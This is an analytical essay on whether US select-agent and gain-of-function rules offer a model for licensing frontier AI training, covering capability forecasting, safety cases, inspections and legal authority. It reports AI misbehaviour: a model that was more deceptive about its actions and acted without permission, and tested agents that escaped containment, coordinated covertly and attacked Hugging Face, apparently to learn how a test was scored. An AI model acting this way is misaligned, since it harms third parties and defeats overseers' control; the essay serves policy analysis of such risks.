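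Researchers have since found ways to anticipate some sudden gains. Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would start to succeed at it without fine-tuning. The method could predict a jump for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. That would help a developer partway through a training run, but it would not reach far enough if the next model used ten times as much. The tests were also ordinary academic benchmarks, where researchers already knew what they were looking for. AISI's forecast for hacking ability in 2025 was based on a direct measure of the danger, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still far exceeded the forecast.

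A reviewer could give some weight to a forecast of a model's general level of ability, but much less to a forecast that it will be unable to do a particular dangerous thing. A proposal OpenAI made in late 2026 faces this difficulty. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that the company wants developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate at each of a series of agreed thresholds. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would be one way to locate those thresholds. It is one of the easier things to forecast, but two models with the same score could differ in hacking ability, so the company proposes using it together with other tests.

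The likelihood test in the biology policy would do little to separate safe training runs from dangerous ones. A biology proposal usually concerns one organism and a few possible results. A frontier training run may produce hundreds of new abilities at once, so it is more like the whole portfolio of 200 projects than any single project. Even if each dangerous ability is unlikely, the chance of getting at least one may well be non-trivial. Reviewers who applied the standard honestly would send almost every frontier run to full review, and would then need another way to identify the dangerous ones.

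A test based on what the developer seeks would be easier to apply, because a reviewer can check whether a training plan includes thousands of exercises in breaking into computers. The test would cover a model built for hacking, as the word "seeks" covers the H5N1 experiments, but it would miss Mythos Preview if Anthropic is right that the model's skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning.

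A safety case can avoid some of these problems because it does not need an accurate forecast. A developer could assume that the model will be considerably more capable than expected and argue that its safeguards would still hold. The reviewer would then judge whether the safeguards were adequate and whether the assumed capability was high enough. This is more like choosing a containment level for an unfamiliar virus than predicting what the virus will do.

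OpenAI has begun to work partly in this way. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access because it cannot yet rely on their alignment (their tendency to do what people intend) during training. It also tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. These tests provide useful evidence, but only from models that already exist. Containment that held against them may fail if the next model is a much better hacker. The developer therefore needs a margin of safety, and its size again depends on a forecast.

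Small trial runs can narrow the uncertainty. In August, while its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, OpenAI used smaller-scale training to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. Biologists similarly sometimes try an experiment first in a weakened strain. However, reviewers can learn little from a trial run about abilities that appear only at full scale, and good behaviour may not carry over from one model to the next. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was more deceptive about what it had done and more willing to go ahead without permission. A reviewer who had approved its training on the assumption that it would behave as acceptably as GPT-6 Astra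 would have been wrong.

OpenAI's decision is whether to continue a run, which makes the reviewer's job easier. Reinforcement learning starts from a model that has already learned to predict text, and a developer may put the same base model through several such runs, as OpenAI hopes to do with the one behind GPT-6.1 Astra. A reviewer can therefore test the existing model, approve a limited amount of further training and then test again. Reviewers of flu research rarely have that option, because one successful experiment may create the whole hazard. If Snell and colleagues' results hold for dangerous abilities, forecasts are also more reliable over a short stretch of training. The decision to train the base model in the first place would still rest largely on forecasts.

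Reviewers would also have to be independent enough to refuse approval. OpenAI says its own Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. Mowshowitz, an outside commentator, thinks fully applying OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement but is unsure it would be enough. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027. That body might compare safety cases across companies, but it would be reviewing the companies that founded it.

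Under OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds, the first check would test how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold lies or what a developer would have to show to pass. GAO objected to much the same gap in P3CO, where agencies that wanted to fund the research could decide for themselves what "reasonably anticipated" meant.

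## Whether the biological rules worked, and whether AI is similar enough to copy them

Anyone who wants to model AI law on the pathogen rules is claiming that those rules reduced risk in biology and that AI resembles biology in the ways that made them work. Nearly all the evidence that the rules reduced risk concerns FSAP. There is much less evidence on the research policies. P3CO's committee reviewed three projects in five years, EcoHealth's growth limit failed, and the 2026 halt clause is too new to judge.

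### Suspensions, interviews and inspections

The evidence about FSAP's effect is indirect, because nobody has observed the same laboratories without the rules. Anderson-Samways and Acharya infer that laboratories would have taken more risks without the programme, partly from a GAO count of 10 entities whose registrations FSAP suspended or revoked for serious violations from 2003 to 2016. About 300 entities were registered in 2016.

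The count shows that FSAP is willing to stop a laboratory's work, but not how many accidents this prevented. The share of laboratories that lost their registration was probably lower than 10 in 300, because laboratories join and leave the programme, so more than 300 must have held a registration at some point in those years.

The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) drew a similar conclusion from 2024, when it suspended or revoked no registrations. Its annual report for that year treats the small number of compliance problems as evidence that most laboratories follow the rules. If both ten suspensions and none are signs of success, the number of suspensions is a poor measure of it. A low number could mean careful laboratories or lenient inspectors.

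Anderson-Samways and Acharya interviewed three former CDC officials, who all thought registration was effective. One, a former inspector, said that every maximum-containment laboratory she knew to have serious problems had lost its registration. All three had worked with the programme, so their approval is weak evidence and their criticisms are more persuasive. They agreed that FSAP deals badly with extreme risks from engineered pathogens, and one complained that some inspectors came straight from university and received five days of training.

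Inspection results come closer to a real comparison. A study of about 2,250 violations found by FSAP inspectors reported that unannounced visits turned up more high-risk violations than scheduled ones. Two of the interviewees said that laboratories clean up, and even fudge data, when they know an inspector is coming. Laboratories evidently respond to inspection, but some of the changes last only as long as the visit. FSAP may also have chosen laboratories it already distrusted for unannounced visits, which would explain part of the difference.

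The government's refusals to allow eight restricted experiments are more direct evidence, because each one stopped a particular project. The results of background checks are harder to interpret, because people can be barred for reasons that have little to do with whether they would misuse a pathogen. The checks identified 18 people in 2024 whom the law bars from access, and the most common reason, which applied to seven of them, was unlawful immigration status.

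### What the accident figures can show

FSAP reports that since 2003, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory workers and made no member of the public ill. The 2024 report, the newest listed in CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* in July 2026, records nine losses, 273 releases and no thefts. A release can mean that an agent escaped its containment equipment or that a worker was exposed to the agent. None of the releases in 2024 made anyone ill.

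This record is much better evidence about common accidents than about rare disasters. Suppose work with select agents had a 1 per cent chance each year of starting a deadly outbreak. The chance of no such outbreak in the 22 years from 2003 to 2024 would be 0.99²², or about 80 per cent. Even with a 10 per cent chance each year, there would be about a one in ten chance of no outbreak. The record therefore makes a very high risk unlikely, but it is too short to separate a safe programme from one that would cause a disaster about once a century. AI rules are largely meant to prevent rare disasters, so a few years without one under an AI law would be even weaker evidence that the law worked.

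The number of reported accidents has risen sharply. USDA and HHS's *Report to Congress on Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Select Agents* (2007) counted 83 reports between February 2003 and the end of 2006, or about 21 a year. The 2024 total of 282 is about 13 times that rate. Laboratories may be having more accidents, but it seems more likely that they have become much better at reporting them, especially because the number of registered entities has mostly fallen since 2015. An AI regulator should expect the same ambiguity in its first reports.

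FSAP received 1,484 of the required identification reports in 2024, about four a day, most often for genetic material from a virus that causes eastern equine encephalitis. Nobody knows how many identifications went unreported, but the volume is good evidence that ordinary diagnostic laboratories can manage the procedure.

### The anthrax shipments and the costs of the rules

In 2015, investigators learned that Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army facility, had sent live anthrax to other laboratories, which became FSAP's best-known failure. Dugway had treated the material to make it safe before shipping it, but according to Anderson-Samways and Acharya, it ignored its own tests showing that the treatment had not worked well enough. The health department then recommended considering independent tests of such material, perhaps because a laboratory would find an outsider's result harder to ignore.

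Dugway had the right information, but nobody outside the organisation saw the result in time to object. A rule that makes AI developers test their models would not, by itself, prevent the same failure.

Most of the evidence on how the rules burdened research comes from researchers' own reports. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, more than 20 per cent of researchers working with select agents said the rules were affecting their ability to collaborate, and about 40 per cent said they had paid for required security upgrades out of research money. These surveys leave out scientists who avoided the field altogether. One of the former officials knew a professor of infectious diseases who had done so. The surveys also measure complaints rather than lost discoveries, and a 2015 literature review found contradictory evidence on whether the rules had held back research.

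Registration can take a long time. One interviewee said a colleague expected to wait a year. Two of the applications FSAP dealt with in 2024 dated from 2019; it approved one, and the other applicant withdrew. The applicants may have caused some of that delay, since a laboratory has to be ready before it can pass inspection.

The rules have also caused useful material to be destroyed. Scientists don't always agree where one microbial species ends and another begins, so a laboratory can be unsure whether it holds a listed agent. By 2016, this sort of ambiguity had led to the destruction of microbial collections in 13 documented cases.

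The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) has probably made work with listed pathogens safer, mainly by deciding who may do it and by sending inspectors. There is much less evidence that American rules have reduced the risk from unlisted pathogens, which are the closer parallel to an unexpectedly capable AI model.

### Named organisms and measured abilities

A laboratory can usually determine whether a sample contains the plague bacterium, and the law then specifies what the laboratory must do. But an AI developer has to judge whether a model can "significantly help" someone build a weapon, and two competent teams may disagree about the same model.

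The difference is smaller than it looks, because officials choose the listed organisms for their abilities. The criteria in a Federal Register notice on select agents include how easily an agent spreads, how stable it is in the air, whether treatments exist, how easy it is to produce and how heavily it would burden the health system. Experts have therefore judged the danger of the listed organisms in advance, so a hospital technician doesn't have to.

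AI regulators can't do this part of the work for a model that does not exist yet. They could list a model after assessing it, which would help with copies of published weights but not with the developer's first discovery that the model is dangerous. In 2010 a National Academies committee considered whether FSAP could escape the same limitation by regulating pathogens according to properties predicted from their genetic sequences. It concluded that such predictions would not be reliable enough for regulation for decades, and possibly for more than a century. The committee also warned that anyone who can predict from a sequence that a pathogen will be dangerous is well on the way to designing one.

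Anderson-Samways and Acharya see a similar problem in AI, where developers could make a model more dangerous by training it on a published test of dangerous behaviour. They also describe the committee's more modest alternative, a database that would put a "yellow flag" on sequences that could create a threat. In AI, the flags could mark behaviours or training methods that preceded dangerous abilities in earlier models. This would give developers some warning, but only of dangers similar to earlier ones.

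### Federal grants and private money

The leading AI developers don't need federal grants, so the gain-of-function policies would not bind them if copied directly. FSAP largely avoids this problem because it applies regardless of who funds the work, and Congress could write an AI statute that did the same.

Without a new statute, the government could still put safety conditions into all federal AI contracts. LawAI thinks courts would probably uphold a presidential order to do this, because the president needs to show only a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient purchasing. A developer could avoid the conditions by giving up government business, but the government might then forbid its contractors to deal with companies that refused them. LawAI calls that step novel and aggressive but probably lawful.

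### What a pause costs

When FSAP suspends a laboratory, its scientists lose time and another group may publish first. An AI company that stops work may lose its lead, its customers and the investors funding its next model, so it is under much more pressure to hide or dispute a bad result. If NIH's account of the EcoHealth case is right, researchers there gave way to that pressure with far less at stake.

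Within one country, a law that stops every developer at the same point leaves none of them behind. This is the usual reply to the worry about losing ground, but it is less convincing when the closest rival is abroad. Biology has never had uniform rules across countries either, though, and the 2012 flu moratorium ended while the United States was still undecided.

Developers could also agree to pause when any one of them builds a dangerous model. LawAI warns that this might count as an illegal agreement to restrict competition under American antitrust law, and that even the possibility could deter cautious company lawyers. The Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements for national defence, which gives the companies a defence against antitrust suits. The 2019 renewal of the Act ran only until September 2025, so this option depends on whether Congress has renewed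 it since.

Competition most weakens the precedents that relied on goodwill, like the flu moratorium. It weakens the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) less, because inspectors can revoke a laboratory's registration however much the laboratory would lose.

### Finding enough inspectors

The great majority of FSAP's inspectors have relevant advanced degrees, including many doctorates in microbiology or related fields. Most of the laboratory staff GAO interviewed thought the inspectors had suitable expertise. But internal reviews in 2015 and 2016 found that inspectors varied in skill and approach, and many inspectors said they needed more training to keep up with the science.

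An AI regulator would find it harder to recruit experts than a biological one does. Biology depends heavily on public money and the government runs major research institutes, so a microbiologist who becomes an inspector may not take a large pay cut, but a specialist in frontier models probably would. One former official also said that people who join the CDC lose touch with hands-on research, and that would happen faster in AI.

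The best reply is that AISI already tests the most advanced models and finds things their developers had not published. A regulator can also add to its staff's knowledge by consulting outside experts, as Britain's laboratory inspectors do when they ask independent committees about new pathogens. So a government can acquire the expertise, at least on AISI's scale, but inspecting several developers throughout the year would take many more people.

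It would also take steady funding. FSAP issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, 88 per cent of them on time, in a year when a funding lapse lasted 43 days (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026). A lapse of that length could matter more for AI, because a developer could finish a substantial part of a training run in six weeks, while the contents of a laboratory's freezer would change little.

### A model that acts during its own test

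A pathogen can infect the person testing it. Unlike a pathogen, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools) can search the laboratory's computers for a way out if it has the skill and the test setup leaves a gap.

The clearest example is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models that were being tested. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. In a brief independent investigation published on 26 August, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

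LawAI notes that Anthropic, Meta and AISI, as well as OpenAI, announced serious containment failures that summer. AISI is a public body, so its failure weakens the case for having the government take over dangerous tests.

Defenders of the comparison can point out that biologists have always treated handling a pathogen as dangerous, which is why they built containment laboratories, and that AI developers could similarly test models on networks with no outside connection. This would address the practical problem, but the identification rule would still be a poor precedent because it lets a diagnostic laboratory test a specimen without a licence. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite a complaint that even in biology this exemption can leave a very dangerous pathogen in a laboratory without proper containment. Copied into AI law, it would exempt testing, which is one of the riskiest steps.

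FSAP's reporting rule for releases suits the break-in better. A laboratory has to report any agent that gets past its containment, even if nobody is hurt. FSAP received 273 such reports in one year, and none involved an illness. The EU's rules on incidents involving AI systems mostly require a report only when there is harm. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that these rules might not have required a report about the Hugging Face break-in. The company is not critical infrastructure under EU law, no sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights is on record, and "property" in the rules seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission has recognised the mismatch and tried to work around it in its guidelines for general-purpose models.

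### The similarities

Research in both fields can be dangerous before anyone sells or publishes anything. One former CDC official contrasted select agents with cars and financial products, where the danger comes from the finished product. In a pathogen laboratory, the danger is in the material the scientists work with. Theft of weights and the Hugging Face break-in show that an AI model can also do harm before release. This similarity supports licensing the research stage. But a laboratory that orders a culture of anthrax knows from the first day that it needs protection, while a training run starts with a harmless model, and the developer may not notice when it becomes dangerous. An AI licence would have to begin early, so it would also cover a lot of harmless work.

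The small number of companies that train frontier models helps a regulator supervise training, but it doesn't help once the weights are public. FSAP oversees 230 entities and 8,902 people with approved access, which is a manageable number. Fewer than 230 companies can afford to train a frontier model, so training looks even easier to supervise. Select agents also turn up regularly in ordinary samples, as the 1,484 identifications in 2024 show, and FSAP copes because the laboratories that find them have to hand them over or destroy them. Published model weights can spread just as widely, but anyone who holds them can make a copy without reporting it to anyone.

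FSAP does best where experts already agree, but experts in both biology and AI disagree about extreme risks. In this respect, AI resembles the part of biology that the select agent rules handle worst. The shared disagreement is therefore a reason for caution, although writers often cite it as a reason to learn from biology.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya think FSAP and Canada's system are good precedents for licensing the riskiest AI research, provided that safer work doesn't need a licence. They would combine fixed checklists with case-by-case judgement, and would slow or pause development if nobody could predict a model's abilities well enough to assess its risk. But they worry that governments will adopt rules this strict only after a disaster, since FSAP was a response to attacks.

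They acknowledge that some of their lessons for AI are general arguments about regulation, or proposals that AI experts already had good reason to support, rather than findings from FSAP's record. FSAP shows that the United States can license dangerous research and enforce the licence, but judging whether such a licence would prevent an AI disaster depends mainly on evidence about AI.

### Could the existing select agent law cover AI models?

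Because some AI models might help a person make a listed pathogen, one could argue that the health department can already regulate them. Bullock (2024) considers this argument in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, the memo that rated FSAP among the less promising federal powers.

The 2002 Act behind FSAP requires the health department to establish "safeguard and security measures to prevent access" to listed agents for terrorism or other crimes. On a very broad reading, a model that can guide someone through making a listed virus provides access to it, and restricting that model is a security measure. Legal scholars have made the related argument that the same clause would let the department require DNA manufacturers to check their orders against a database of dangerous pathogens. One office in the department also seems to believe it could make rules against new synthetic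 pathogens.

LawAI doubts that any of this would be enough. The department's existing rules under that clause cover only transfers of agents and toxins, and it appears to read its powers far too narrowly to regulate AI. If it tried to license AI models under that clause alone, courts would probably find that it had exceeded the authority Congress gave it. Mark and Scher list administrative law among the three main sources of legal risk for American AI rules, and a licensing scheme based on a strained reading of one sentence would be easy to challenge.

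The department also lacks the staff and technical knowledge to regulate general-purpose models, though LawAI thinks it might be able to regulate specialised ones for tasks such as drug discovery and gene editing. Even a successful attempt would cover only help with biological agents, not the hacking ability of Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra.

A U.S. Senate bill cites testimony that the government may lack the authority to respond adequately to extreme national security risks from frontier models.

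Other existing laws have reached further. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, notes that in an executive order of 2 June 2026 the US administration expressly declined to create any mandatory licence for new AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed public access to them. The think tank regards this and the administration's other measures as a de facto licensing system. LawAI's memo had rated export law among the most promising powers two years earlier, and the Dutch government had used export law in much the same way against Fouchier's paper. Export controls can keep a model from the public at short notice, but they were not written to govern when a developer tests a model, whom it notifies of a bad result, or how it secures the weights in the meantime.
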